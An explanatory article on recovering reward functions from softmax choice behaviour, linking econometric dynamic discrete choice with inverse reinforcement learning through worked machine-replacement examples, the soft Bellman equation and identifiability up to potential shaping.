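# Recovering the reward behind a softmax policy in dynamic discrete choice and inverse reinforcement learning

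## The decision problem and the two fields that invert it

Dynamic discrete choice (DDC) and inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) are two families of methods for inferring what a decision maker wants from a record of what they did. DDC belongs to structural econometrics, the branch of economics that estimates the preferences and beliefs behind behaviour, and IRL belongs to machine learning. Both deal with people or firms who repeatedly choose from a finite list of actions, where each choice changes the situation they face later. The two literatures developed separately, with different vocabularies and purposes, but *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026), a survey of both, shows that their mathematics is now very close.

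### From payoffs to behaviour

Researchers in both fields describe the decision maker's situation as a Markov decision problem. For example, an owner has one machine, which is either new (N) or worn (W). These are the *states*, written s. Each period the owner either keeps the machine or replaces it. These are the *actions*, written a. Keeping the machine leaves the owner with a worn one next period, and replacing it leaves the owner with a new one. The *transition law* P(s'|s,a) gives the probability of each next state s' after action a in state s. In this example every probability is 0 or 1, but in most applications transitions are random. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action.

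The *reward* r(s,a) is the owner's payoff for one period, net of costs. The *discount factor* β, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much future payoffs count. With β = 0.9, a payoff of 1 next period is worth 0.9 today, and a payoff of 1 every period forever, starting today, is worth 10.

A *policy* π(a|s) is a decision rule: it gives the probability of each action in each state. (Economists also use the word for a tax or a regulation, which is a different thing.) The *state value* V(s) of a policy is the total discounted reward that the owner can expect from state s onwards by following it:

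V(s) = E[ r(s₀,a₀) + β r(s₁,a₁) + β² r(s₂,a₂) + … | s₀ = s ].

The *action value* Q(s,a), which economists call the choice-specific value, is the reward of taking action a now plus the discounted expected value of wherever that leads:

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + β Σ P(s'|s,a) V(s'), with the sum running over next states s'.

In each state, an owner who optimises exactly picks the action with the highest Q, so V(s) is the maximum of Q(s,a) over actions. This condition is the Bellman equation, and it has a unique solution.

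Suppose that running a new machine earns 2, running a worn one earns nothing, and replacing a machine costs 1 in either state. A natural guess at the best policy is to keep a new machine and replace a worn one. Under this policy, V(N) = 2 + 0.9 V(W) and V(W) = −1 + 0.9 V(N), so V(N) ≈ 5.79 and V(W) ≈ 4.21, and we can compute the action values from these.

| State | Action | Reward | Next state | Q(s,a) |
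|---|---|---|---|---|
| New | Keep | 2 | Worn | 5.79 |
| New | Replace | −1 | New | 4.21 |
| Worn | Keep | 0 | Worn | 3.79 |
| Worn | Replace | −1 | New | 4.21 |

Keeping has the higher Q in the new state and replacing does in the worn state, so the guess was right. Replacing a worn machine is better even though the immediate reward is lower, because it leads to a new machine next period and Q includes the value of future periods.

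This is the forward problem: the reward is given, and the task is to find the behaviour.

### From behaviour back to payoffs

In the inverse problem, an observer sees the owners' choices but not their payoffs. After watching many such machines for a long time, the observer finds that owners replace a new machine with probability 0.2 and a worn one with probability 0.5. The observer also knows how machines wear and that β = 0.9, and wants to infer which payoffs produced these choices.

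That is the inverse problem, and it is common. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) gives the examples of an economist watching workers choose between job offers, a health researcher seeing which treatments physicians pick, and an engineer recording expert pilots flying a helicopter. In each case the log contains states, actions and next states, but no rewards.

The made-up payoffs above show one reason the question is hard. An owner who acts optimally never keeps a worn machine, and the optimal policy is the same whether running a worn machine pays 0, −1,000 or any other amount below about 0.42. Setting every payoff to zero makes the problem worse, because the owner is then indifferent and every policy is optimal.

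An exact optimiser randomises between two actions only when they are equally good, and even then optimality does not determine whether it chooses one with probability 0.2 or 0.7. To explain the observed probabilities, a researcher therefore has to add an account of why choices look random. Economists and machine learning researchers added different accounts, but both imply the same formula.

The observer could record the choice probabilities, 0.2 when new and 0.5 when worn, without recovering the reward. Machine learning researchers call this imitation learning, or behavioural cloning in its simplest form. Rawat and Rust point out that it corresponds to what economists call reduced-form modelling, which summarises behaviour without inferring preferences. It does not assume that the owner is rational, and it can even support predictions if past conditions varied enough to show how behaviour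 changed with them.

The two frequencies alone aren't enough to predict how the owner will respond to a change with no precedent in the data, such as a doubling of the replacement price. An observer who knew the owner's payoffs could raise the replacement cost, solve the forward problem again and read off the new policy. Predictions of behaviour after the payoffs or the transitions have changed are called counterfactuals, and they are the main reason to want an explanation as well as an imitation.

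Rawat and Rust give the example of car taxes in Denmark, which have long been among the highest in the world and have varied so little that past data reveal almost nothing about the effect of cutting them. Gillingham and colleagues (2022) instead estimated consumers' preferences under the existing tax and used them to compute what would happen under other rates. They concluded that a lower tax on new cars combined with a higher fuel tax could make most Danes better off, raise revenue and reduce emissions. The conclusions about revenue and emissions might not require a reward function, but the one about welfare does, because choice frequencies alone don't measure whether people are better off.

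### How economists came to the problem

The econometric line starts with choices made without regard to the future. In 1973 Daniel McFadden set out a statistical model of a person choosing once among several alternatives, such as ways of getting to work. Each alternative has a utility, part of which the researcher can measure and part of which only the chooser sees. The person chooses the alternative with the highest utility, but the choice looks random to the researcher, so the model assigns it a probability.

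John Rust applied this idea to sequential decisions in *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines* (1987). The paper studies how Harold Zurcher, who ran maintenance at the bus company in Madison, Wisconsin, decided each month whether to keep or replace each bus's engine. The estimates use ten years of monthly records on 104 buses. The two-state machine above is a simplified version of this problem, with "new" and "worn" in place of the odometer reading.

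The Madison records also show why the hidden part matters. Among 37 buses of a single 1975 model, engines were replaced at mileages from about 121,000 to about 387,000. A single mileage threshold for all the buses could not produce that spread. Rust proposed that Zurcher knew things about each bus that the records left out, and the model treats these as random shocks to the payoff of each action. Zurcher's decisions can then be optimal and still look noisy to someone who has only the records.

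Operations researchers had written a great deal about optimal replacement before 1987, mostly to recommend maintenance rules. They assumed a cost function and derived the best rule from it. Rust described the bus study as solving the "inverse" problem of finding the costs that would make the observed decisions optimal. Rust estimated these costs in order to make predictions, and used the model to derive a demand curve for new engines, which shows how many replacements the company would make at different prices.

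Economists in this tradition still mainly want to know how people would respond to an untried tax or subsidy, and whether those people would gain or lose by it. If the estimated reward is wrong in a way that matters for the new situation, their answers will be wrong too, even if the model fits the old data well.

### How machine learners came to the problem

In 1964, the engineer Rudolf Kalman asked a version of this question, namely which objectives would make a given linear control rule optimal. The machine-learning literature mostly starts with Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). Reinforcement learning solves the forward problem by trial and error, as a program acts, collects rewards and adjusts its policy. This works well when the reward is obvious, as in chess, where a win counts 1 and a loss −1. It is much harder to decide what reward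 a robot should receive at each moment while it scrambles an egg. Ng and Russell proposed inferring the reward from demonstrations by someone who already does the task well. They also saw a scientific use for the method, which was to find out what a person or an animal is optimising.

They also noticed that many rewards make the same policy optimal, and called this degeneracy. To choose among the rewards consistent with the demonstrations, they used a heuristic that prefers one under which the expert's policy beats the alternatives by as much as possible. This selects a reward, but the preference for a wide margin is the researcher's choice and doesn't come from the data.

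The ambiguity does no harm for some purposes. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) gives an algorithm whose policy performs nearly as well as the expert's under the expert's unknown reward, even though the algorithm may never find that reward. That is enough for an engineer who only wants a helicopter that flies like the expert's in the same conditions. Rust, however, needed to know the costs themselves so that he could change one of them.

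Real demonstrators are also inconsistent, so a method that requires the expert to beat every alternative works poorly. Brian Ziebart and colleagues (2008) therefore introduced a probabilistic model. Among all the behaviours that match the expert's on average, they chose the one with the highest entropy, a measure of randomness, reasoning that this assumes the least beyond the data. In later versions, the demonstrator acts as if each period's reward included a bonus for randomness. The model has no hidden shocks, but it implies the same choice probabilities that economists were already using.

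Machine learning researchers mostly want a reward so that they can train an agent with it. This aim is less demanding than the economists' as long as the agent stays in the environment where the demonstrations were collected. When the agent has to work in a new environment, the two aims are largely the same, because its behavior there is a kind of counterfactual.

### Route preferences in Google Maps

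Route recommendation is the largest published application of IRL that Rawat and Rust know of. Travellers choosing a route trade off arrival time, tolls, directness and road surface, and Barnes (2023) explains in *World scale inverse reinforcement learning in Google Maps* that the most natural evidence of how they do so is the way they travel. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (Barnes et al., 2023) describes the system. The states are about 200 million road segments, and the actions are the turns from one segment to the next. The training data are 110 million trips. The reward function has 360 million parameters, nearly all of them separate adjustments for individual road links.

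The baseline was a hand-tuned rule that took the fastest route, with added penalties for things like U-turns and unpaved roads. Worldwide, it picked the driver's exact route about 43% of the time, compared with about 50% for the learned reward, a relative gain of 15.9%. For mopeds and scooters, which the team could test only in a handful of cities, the gain was 24.1%.

The team had a practical reason to learn a reward, even though a policy would have imitated drivers just as directly. The correct turn at a junction depends on where the driver is going, so a policy needs separate entries for every destination. The reward for each link is the same for all destinations, so Google can compute it once, store it, and use an ordinary shortest-path search to find the best route between any two points. This is a mild form of the advantage economists look for, because the preferences still apply when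 the destination changes.

The 360 million numbers are not necessarily preferences. In Nottingham, the map data wrongly marked one road as private because of a gate that nobody ever closes, and training gave the gated stretch a large positive adjustment to cancel the error. The adjustment improves the recommended route, but drivers presumably don't prefer roads with gates. The Google team acknowledge that different rewards can lead to the same trips and that some of what the system learns will not reflect what travellers want.

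Their comparison of methods supports the same conclusion. They fitted the same large reward model with three estimators. One assumed that drivers weigh every possible continuation of a route, another that they consider only the best continuation, and the third mixed the two. In the test cities, the three matched drivers' exact routes 50.1%, 49.9% and 50.3% of the time. Accuracies this close hardly distinguish the three accounts of human planning, and they provide little evidence about which fitted reward is nearer the truth.

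### One equation, several rewards

The two fields use the same model in the versions that matter here, so differences between models don't explain disagreements like this. Kang proves that DDC with the standard payoff shocks and IRL with a matching entropy bonus give the same action values and choice probabilities for a given reward, with each action's probability proportional to exp(Q(s,a)). No amount of data on states and actions could show whether payoff shocks or an entropy bonus produced the choices.

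Both fields use the same equation to get from reward to choices, but their estimators can recover different rewards from the same choices. The documentation of econirl, a software package that implements methods from both fields, includes a simulated *Bus engine replacement* study in which the true operating cost is 0.01 per unit of mileage. Four estimators gave 0.011 or 0.012. A fifth, a neural-network method called GLADIUS, gave 0.029, nearly three times the true value, yet it reproduced the choice probabilities almost as well as the others.

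## Why taste shocks and an entropy bonus give the same choice probabilities

Both fields use a formula in which each action's probability is proportional to exp(Q(s,a)/σ), where σ measures the noise. Machine learning researchers call this a softmax policy. They derive it by solving a small constrained maximisation problem, while economists derive it from a property of the largest of several random numbers. The equivalence can fail if any assumption in either derivation does not hold.

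### Payoff shocks

In a DDC model the machine owner sees a shock ε(a) for each action before choosing. Perhaps a mechanic happens to be free this week, or the engine sounds rough. The owner then picks the action with the largest Q(s,a) + ε(a). Rust assumed that the shocks simply add to the reward, that they are independent across actions and periods, and that each follows a Gumbel distribution (also called type I extreme value):

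Pr(ε ≤ x) = exp(−exp(−(x − δ)/σ)).

Here σ sets the spread and δ the location. The mean is δ + 0.577σ, so shocks with mean zero need δ = −0.577σ.

Write z(a) for exp(Q(s,a)/σ) and Z for the sum of z(a) over actions. The largest total falls below x only if every total does, and since the shocks are independent we can multiply the probabilities:

Pr(largest total ≤ x) = exp(−Z exp(−(x − δ)/σ)).

This is another Gumbel distribution with the same spread, moved up by σ log Z. If the shocks have mean zero, the expected value of the best action is therefore

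V(s) = σ log Σ exp(Q(s,a)/σ), with the sum running over actions.

For the choice probability, take one action k and one value x. The density for k having a total of exactly x while every other total is lower is

(z(k)/σ) exp(−(x − δ)/σ) exp(−Z exp(−(x − δ)/σ)).

That is z(k)/Z times the density of the largest total at x. Integrating over x leaves z(k)/Z, which is the softmax:

π(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a)/σ) / Σ exp(Q(s,b)/σ), with the sum running over actions b.

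The fraction z(k)/Z doesn't depend on x, so the winning total averages V(s) whichever action wins. The average shock on an action, in the periods when the owner chooses it, is therefore V(s) − Q(s,a), which equals −σ log π(a|s). The owner chooses an unlikely action only when its shock is large. Averaging over actions gives −σ Σ π(a|s) log π(a|s), which is σ times the entropy of the policy, so the economists' model contains an entropy term even though the owner doesn't value randomness.

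The future brings in nothing new. Next period's shocks are independent of today's, so before seeing them the owner values arriving in state s' at V(s'). Putting this value into the definition of Q gives the soft Bellman equation, which has a log-sum-exp in place of the maximum:

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + β Σ P(s'|s,a) σ log Σ exp(Q(s',b)/σ), where the outer sum is over next states s' and the inner sum is over actions b.

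*Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) points out that the model reduces to McFadden's model of a one-off choice when the discount factor β is 0.

Solving it for the two-state machine, with the same made-up payoffs as before, β = 0.9 and σ = 1, gives these values:

| State | Action | Q(s,a) | Choice probability | Average shock when chosen | Total |
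|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New | Keep | 9.25 | 0.86 | 0.16 | 9.41 |
| New | Replace | 7.47 | 0.14 | 1.94 | 9.41 |
| Worn | Keep | 7.25 | 0.45 | 0.81 | 8.06 |
| Worn | Replace | 7.47 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 8.06 |

The action values are higher than the exact optimiser's because the owner can now take advantage of good shocks in this period and every later one.

### A bonus for randomness

Now drop the shocks and let the agent choose the probabilities directly. In each period an entropy-regularised agent collects the reward plus σ times the entropy of its policy in that state. Given the action values, its problem in state s is to choose probabilities q(a) that maximise

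Σ q(a) Q(s,a) − σ Σ q(a) log q(a), subject to Σ q(a) = 1.

Attach a Lagrange multiplier η to the constraint and set the derivative with respect to q(a) to zero:

Q(s,a) − σ log q(a) − σ − η = 0.

Only Q(s,a) and log q(a) vary with the action, so q(a) must be proportional to exp(Q(s,a)/σ). Making the probabilities sum to one gives the softmax policy again. This policy is the unique maximizer because the objective is strictly concave. Every action keeps some probability because the marginal bonus grows without limit as q(a) approaches zero.

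The solution can be written as σ log q(a) = Q(s,a) − σ log Z. Substituting this into the objective cancels the Q terms and leaves σ log Z. The agent's value is therefore the same log-sum-exp as with taste shocks, and the same soft Bellman equation follows.

### One reward, one policy

The equation has exactly one solution if rewards are bounded and β is below 1, so two models that satisfy it behave the same way.

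Let T be the operation that takes any table of action values and returns the right-hand side of the soft Bellman equation. Take two tables, Q₁ and Q₂, and let Δ be the largest gap between their entries. (Mathematicians call this the sup-norm distance.) Since Q₁ never exceeds Q₂ by more than Δ,

Σ exp(Q₁(s,a)/σ) ≤ exp(Δ/σ) Σ exp(Q₂(s,a)/σ).

Taking logs and multiplying by σ shows that V₁(s) is at most V₂(s) + Δ. Swapping the tables gives the reverse bound, so the state values differ by at most Δ. The rewards cancel when we subtract TQ₂ from TQ₁. Averaging over next states cannot widen the gap, and discounting multiplies it by β, so TQ₁ and TQ₂ differ by at most βΔ.

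An operation that shrinks every gap in this way is a contraction. Applying T to two different solutions would leave both unchanged but also shrink the gap between them, which is impossible, so there can be only one solution. Applying T repeatedly from any starting table converges to it. With β = 0.9, 44 rounds reduce the error to less than 1% of its initial size.

Under softmax, each reward therefore gives a unique Q and a unique policy. An exact optimiser also has a unique Q, but its policy may not be unique if actions tie, as they do when every payoff is zero. In that case, a softmax owner chooses each of the two actions with probability 1/2 in both states. Having only one policy per reward removes one source of ambiguity from the inverse problem, although many rewards can still lead to the same policy.

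### The equivalence and its conditions

Kang proves that, from the same starting distribution, the two models give the same probability for every sequence of states and actions. The proof assumes that the models share states, actions, transitions, reward and discount factor, that the DDC shocks are independent Gumbel draws with mean zero and scale 1, and that the weight on entropy is also 1. The derivations above show the same for any σ used as both the shock scale and the entropy weight. The two must match, as econirl's *Soft Bellman and DDC-MaxEnt Equivalence* stresses, and choosing σ sets the unit of reward. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Explicit Policy Estimates* (Sanghvi, Usami and colleagues, 2021) extends the result to estimation, showing that a standard DDC method and a standard IRL method follow the same gradient when the reward is linear in known features.

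The condition on the mean is a matter of bookkeeping. If every shock has mean μ, then μ is added to the expected maximum in every state. Suppose that this raises every Q by a constant c. A constant passes straight through the log-sum-exp, so the soft Bellman equation requires c = β(c + μ), or

c = βμ/(1 − β).

Adding the same number to every action value does not change the softmax policy. The textbook Gumbel distribution with δ = 0 and σ = 1 has mean μ = 0.577, which raises every Q by 5.2 when β = 0.9 and by 57 when β = 0.99. Two programs can therefore report very different action values for the same reward and behaviour. The policy is unaffected only if μ is the same everywhere. A mean that varied between states would act as extra reward for being in some of them, and a forward-looking owner would take that into account when choosing.

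### Entropy over whole paths

The agent above earns its bonus for randomness in its own choices, whereas the first maximum entropy method assigned probabilities to whole paths. In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) gave each path through a deterministic environment a probability proportional to the exponential of its total reward. When transitions were random, they multiplied this by the transition probabilities along the path. They justified this approximation by assuming that randomness in the transitions has little effect on behaviour.

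Adding up the paths that begin with each action shows what the approximation does. Leaving out discounting, the action values satisfy

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + σ log Σ P(s'|s,a) exp(V(s')/σ),

where the soft Bellman equation has the plain average of V(s'). The exponential gives good outcomes far too much weight. Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, reaches the same recursion by treating control as a problem of statistical inference, and warns that it produces risk-seeking behaviour. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains the optimism as an implicit assumption that the agent can influence the dynamics.

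Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give an example in which an agent can reach a goal worth 1 by a safe road or try a shortcut. The shortcut leads to the goal half the time and to a disaster worth −100 the other half. Its expected value is −49.5, so with σ = 1 and no discounting, the soft Bellman equation gives it a probability of about 10⁻²². Under the path formula, the shortcut has a value of 1 − log 2, about 0.31, and a probability of one third.

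The shortcut's probability under the path formula never falls below one third, however large the penalty for the disaster, because the good outcome alone contributes half as much weight as the safe road. A researcher who fitted the formula to cautious travellers would have to explain their caution some other way, such as by inventing a reward for the scenery on the safe road.

Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, removed the problem by maximising *causal entropy*, which adds up the randomness of each action given only what the agent knows when it acts. Gleave and Toyer show that the entropy of a whole path is the causal entropy plus the entropy of the transitions, so maximising path entropy would reward an agent for seeking out unpredictable consequences. When transitions are random, the path distribution with the highest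 entropy may also be one that no policy can produce under the true dynamics, as *Maximum Causal Entropy IRL in Mean-Field Games and GNEP Framework* (2024) notes.

Maximising causal entropy gives the soft Bellman equation with the plain average, so this is the version that matches DDC. The 2010 paper covers finite horizons. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics* (2016) credits Bloem and Bambos (2014) with extending this to an infinite horizon, the usual setting in DDC.

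Deterministic transitions have zero entropy, so the two kinds of entropy agree. The 2008 paper modelled taxi routes through Pittsburgh, where turning left reliably puts the driver on the road to the left, so the problem did not affect its main application. The difference matters for a bus, which accumulates mileage at random.

### Softmax over a hard Q

Two models that both use a softmax formula can still disagree, because the action values inside it may differ. Bayesian IRL, which Ramachandran and Amir introduced in 2007, infers a probability distribution over rewards instead of a single best estimate. It usually assumes that π(a|s) is proportional to exp(Q*(s,a)), where Q* solves the standard Bellman equation with a hard maximum. The demonstrator in this model chooses noisily now but plans as if all its later choices will be optimal.

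For the two-state machine, putting the hard action values into a softmax gives replacement probabilities of 0.17 for a new machine and 0.60 for a worn one. The soft action values gave 0.14 and 0.55. Keeping is more attractive in the soft model because keeping leads to a worn machine, for which keeping and replacing have similar values, so favourable shocks are worth more.

The mismatch also distorts the inferred reward. Suppose the soft model generated the data and an observer knows replacement costs 1. If the observer fits the hard-Q model, running a worn machine appears to earn 0.39 instead of nothing, and running a new one 2.39 instead of 2. The hard-Q model still fits both choice probabilities perfectly. The distortion comes from using the hard Q, not from the Bayesian part of Bayesian IRL, since a researcher could also put a prior over rewards and use the soft Q.

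Ziebart and colleagues illustrated the difference in 2008 with three equally good routes from A to B, two of which share their first stretch and then fork. The maximum entropy model gives each route a probability of one third, because the fork is worth an extra log 2. The hard-Q model gives the fork no extra value, so the separate route gets one half and the other two get a quarter each. The hard-Q model's probabilities change on the return trip, because the roads branch at different places.

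They also compared the models on held-out taxi trips. The maximum entropy model's predicted routes shared slightly more of their distance with the real ones than the hard-Q model's did (78.8% against 77.3%), and its average log probability was higher (−6.85 against −7.91). Part of the gap in log probability may arise because they trained the maximum entropy model on a restricted class of reasonably good paths.

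### Shocks that are correlated or not Gumbel

One third each may not be the right answer. If the two forking routes differ only in which side of a park they pass, a driver with a private reason to avoid one probably has the same reason to avoid the other. Their shocks are then correlated, and two near-copies of a route shouldn't attract twice as many drivers as one. Independent Gumbel shocks can't produce this pattern, because they make the odds between two actions in a state depend only on those actions' Q values, whatever else is available. Economists call this property independence of irrelevant alternatives.

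The derivation fails at its first step for other shock distributions. For example, the largest of several normal draws isn't normally distributed. The choice probabilities are then no longer a softmax, and the expected maximum is no longer a log-sum-exp. Rawat and Rust observe that neither quantity has a closed formula under normal shocks, so researchers have to approximate both by computer. The choice probabilities still maximise expected action value plus some bonus, which convex duality supplies because the expected maximum is a convex function of the action values, but that bonus isn't the entropy that IRL uses.

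Shocks that persist over time are a bigger problem. If the rough engine noise the owner hears today will still be there next month, it is part of the owner's state and affects the value of keeping the machine. The recorded state is no longer enough to predict behaviour, because past choices carry information about the noise. Rawat and Rust describe independence over time as a restrictive assumption that researchers make largely for computational reasons. Simulation methods can relax it, but they require considerable computation.

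### What the entropy term stands for

Even where the equivalence holds, σ times the entropy has a different interpretation in each model. In DDC it is real payoff that the owner gets from the shocks, and the owner never randomises.

Taken literally, the entropy-regularised model gives the agent a taste for randomising. Rawat and Rust find this hard to motivate for people, who in the economists' framework care about a policy only for the rewards it brings. This taste also conflicts with Independence, a standard axiom of rational choice. Under Independence, someone who is indifferent between two options gains nothing by tossing a coin to choose between them, whereas an agent with an entropy bonus strictly prefers to toss the coin.

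In *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, Pitis (2026) resolves the conflict by applying independence only to lotteries that the environment runs. Where the agent itself chooses, Pitis instead imposes independence of irrelevant alternatives and a monotonicity condition, and proves that together these assumptions lead uniquely to the softmax policy and the soft Bellman equation. Whether to use the soft or the hard equation then depends on whether the agent values its own ability to choose. That is a sensible question for someone designing an artificial agent, but the proof doesn't show that a bus company's maintenance manager has such a preference.

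Many IRL researchers don't take the bonus literally. Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey treat it as a device for prediction. Suppose that a forecaster knows only some averages of the demonstrator's behaviour and incurs a penalty of −log p whenever the demonstrator takes an action to which the forecast gave probability p. The distribution with maximum causal entropy minimises the worst-case expected penalty. This justifies the softmax as a cautious forecast but doesn't establish what the demonstrator enjoys.

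Gleave and Toyer instead interpret the entropy bonus as letting the model treat suboptimal actions as random mistakes. This describes a single choice well enough but fits the soft Bellman equation badly, because someone who planned with that equation would count future mistakes as a benefit. A person who expects to make no mistakes would plan with the hard Q, as in Bayesian IRL, and one who expects to make them would count them as a loss.

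Economists have another interpretation, called rational inattention. Rawat and Rust cite Matějka and McKay (2015), in whose model a person doesn't know exactly what each option is worth but can give up some utility to learn more. If the utility given up follows an entropy formula, the best strategy is to learn a little and then choose with softmax probabilities, at least when the options look alike beforehand. The choices are noisy because the person stops learning when more information isn't worth the lost utility. This model covers only a single choice, and Rawat and Rust point out that a sequential version would have to include the person's beliefs in the state, because what someone learns today is still useful tomorrow.

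These readings can give different answers about who gains from a policy. Suppose a regulator orders every owner to keep new machines and replace worn ones. An owner who starts with a new machine then earns 5.79 in discounted rewards. Before the order, the softmax owner's value was 9.41, with 3.74 from rewards and 5.67 from the entropy term. If the entropy term is payoff from shocks, the order lowers the owner's value by 3.62, because the owner can no longer act on good private reasons. The loss is the same if the term reflects a taste for randomising. If the noise was error, the 5.67 was never part of the owner's payoff, and the order makes the owner better off by 2.05.

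The same issue arises whenever a researcher uses the log-sum-exp to measure welfare. Adding a copy of an existing option raises V, but this is a real gain only if people have private reasons to prefer one copy on a given day, not if they choose between the copies by mistake. Under rational inattention, the cost of information must also be subtracted. In a one-off choice among n options that look alike beforehand, the resulting expected value is σ log n below V.

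Choice data can't distinguish taste shocks from an entropy bonus, but other evidence could. For example, a workshop log with a specific fault listed for most of the early engine replacements would be a good reason to count the shocks as part of the payoff.

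## What choice probabilities reveal about the reward

Each reward leads to exactly one softmax policy, but an observer has to infer the reward from the policy. Suppose the observer knows every choice probability exactly, as well as the transition law P, the discount factor β and the distribution of the shocks. *Identification* is the question of whether this information determines the reward uniquely. It narrows down the reward considerably but always leaves one number per state free, so the reward is not uniquely determined.

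### From odds to action values

With σ = 1, taking logs of the softmax formula gives

log π(a|s) = Q(s,a) − V(s),

where V(s) is the log-sum-exp of the action values in state s. V(s) is the same for every action, so it drops out when we compare two of them:

log π(a|s) − log π(b|s) = Q(s,a) − Q(s,b).

The log-odds between two actions therefore equals the difference between their action values. Owners in the example keep a new machine with probability 0.8 and replace it with probability 0.2, so keeping it must be worth log 4, or about 1.39, more than replacing it. They replace worn machines half the time, so keeping a worn machine and replacing it have equal value.

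The choices determine these gaps and nothing else about Q. Adding 100 to both action values in the worn state would not change the odds there. The amount added can also differ between states, so the odds don't show which state the owner would rather be in.

Economists call this step Hotz–Miller inversion, after Joseph Hotz and Robert Miller, who showed in 1993 that it also works for other shock distributions. Magnac and Thesmar (2002), in *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes*, write the general version as a function that turns the choice probabilities in a state into gaps in action value. The function depends only on the distribution of the shocks, and for Gumbel shocks it is the log-odds. For independent normal shocks with the same variance, a probability of 0.8 would imply a gap of 1.53 instead of 1.39. Even the gaps therefore depend partly on an assumption about shocks that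 nobody observes.

### Counting the unknowns

If there are |S| states and |A| actions, the reward has |S||A| numbers. The probabilities in each state sum to one, so the policy supplies only |S|(|A| − 1) independent numbers, which is |S| too few. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) uses this count to explain its main result.

The machine has four payoffs and two free choice probabilities, so two degrees of freedom in the payoffs remain undetermined. A problem with 100 states and five actions has 500 payoffs and 400 free probabilities, which leaves 100 undetermined. Adding actions reduces the undetermined share of the reward, but there is still one undetermined number per state.

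A count like this is only suggestive, because it doesn't show which rewards fit the same behaviour. Two short proofs do.

### Potential shaping leaves the policy unchanged

Choose any bounded function Φ(s) of the state, called a *potential*, and change the reward to

r̃(s,a) = r(s,a) + Φ(s) − β E[Φ(s')|s,a].

This is *potential shaping*. It adds Φ(s) to the owner's reward in today's state and subtracts the discounted expected potential of tomorrow's state. Tomorrow the owner receives the potential of the new state, which cancels that subtraction on average. Over an infinite horizon, everything cancels except the first term, Φ(s₀), which doesn't depend on what the owner does and so gives them no reason to choose differently.

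To prove this for the softmax policy, we can guess the new action values and check them, as econirl's *Identification and Anchors* does. The guess is Q̃(s,a) = Q(s,a) + Φ(s). Adding the same number to every action value in a state raises the log-sum-exp by that number, so the new state value is V(s) + Φ(s). The right-hand side of the soft Bellman equation for r̃ is then

r(s,a) + Φ(s) − β E[Φ(s')|s,a] + β E[V(s') + Φ(s')|s,a].

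The two expected potentials cancel, leaving r(s,a) + β E[V(s')|s,a] + Φ(s) = Q(s,a) + Φ(s), so the guess solves the equation. The equation has only one bounded solution, so Q(s,a) + Φ(s) gives the action values for r̃. These differ from the old values by Φ(s) for every action in state s, so the softmax policy doesn't change.

Adding a constant k to every payoff is a special case, with Φ equal to k/(1 − β) in every state.

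### Rewards with the same policy differ by a potential

Now suppose that two rewards, r₁ and r₂, produce the same policy under the same P and β. Call their state values V₁ and V₂. For each of them,

log π(a|s) = rᵢ(s,a) + β E[Vᵢ(s')|s,a] − Vᵢ(s).

The left-hand side is the same for both. Subtracting one equation from the other and rearranging gives

r₂(s,a) − r₁(s,a) = Φ(s) − β E[Φ(s')|s,a], where Φ(s) = V₂(s) − V₁(s).

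Two rewards that produce the same policy differ by potential shaping, where the potential is the difference between their state values. The rewards that fit a given policy are therefore exactly those obtained by shaping any one of them, and they form an *equivalence class*. The argument also works for other known shock distributions, because V(s) − Q(s,a) still depends only on the choice probabilities.

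We can now list every reward that fits:

r(s,a) = log π(a|s) + V(s) − β E[V(s')|s,a].

As Cao and colleagues prove, any function V will do, and each choice of V gives exactly one reward. The missing numbers are the state values. Three rewards that fit the machine owners' choices perfectly, with β = 0.9, show how much freedom this leaves:

| | Log of the policy | Replacing costs 1 | Running earns nothing |
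|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a new machine | −0.22 | 1.21 | 0 |
| Replace a new machine | −1.61 | −1 | −0.96 |
| Keep a worn machine | −0.69 | −0.18 | 0 |
| Replace a worn machine | −0.69 | −1 | 0.42 |
| V(new) | 0 | 6.09 | 6.46 |
| V(worn) | 0 | 5.18 | 6.93 |

The middle reward describes an ordinary business, in which new machines make money and replacements are expensive. Under the last reward, machines earn nothing in use, and the only positive payoff comes from replacing a worn one, as if a dealer gave a generous trade-in price, so the owner would rather have a worn machine than a new one. Even if we knew the owners' choice probabilities exactly, we couldn't rule out this last reward.

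Some quantities are the same under all three rewards. Consider two plans for an owner with a new machine: keep it now and replace it next period, or replace it in both periods. Both plans leave the owner with a new machine after two periods, so any potential adds the same amount to each. Under all three rewards, the first plan earns 2.21 more in discounted payoffs. Magnac and Thesmar show that such a comparison is identified in general when one plan takes some action now and a reference action next period, the other takes the reference action in both periods, and both continue optimally afterwards. More generally, shaping adds Φ(s₀) to the value of every policy that starts in s₀, so the difference in value between any two policies is the same for every reward in the class, provided that P and β stay the same.

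### Who proved what

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) introduced potential shaping to machine learning in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. They were working on the forward problem, where programmers often give a learning agent extra rewards for progress. An agent that earns a bonus for each step towards a goal, with no penalty for steps away, may learn to walk in circles. Ng and colleagues proved that extra rewards based on a potential never change which policies are optimal.

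They also proved that potentials are necessary when we know nothing about the environment, because any other additive change to the reward may make the agent behave suboptimally in some environment. The converse proved above is different because it concerns one known environment.

Cao and colleagues point out that potentials don't account for all the rewards that fit an exact optimiser's behaviour in a fixed environment. For example, the exact optimiser in the first machine example replaces worn machines whether the reward for running one is 0 or −1,000, and no potential can change that reward while leaving the other three unchanged. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) therefore extends the 1999 result by describing all the transformations that preserve optimal policies.

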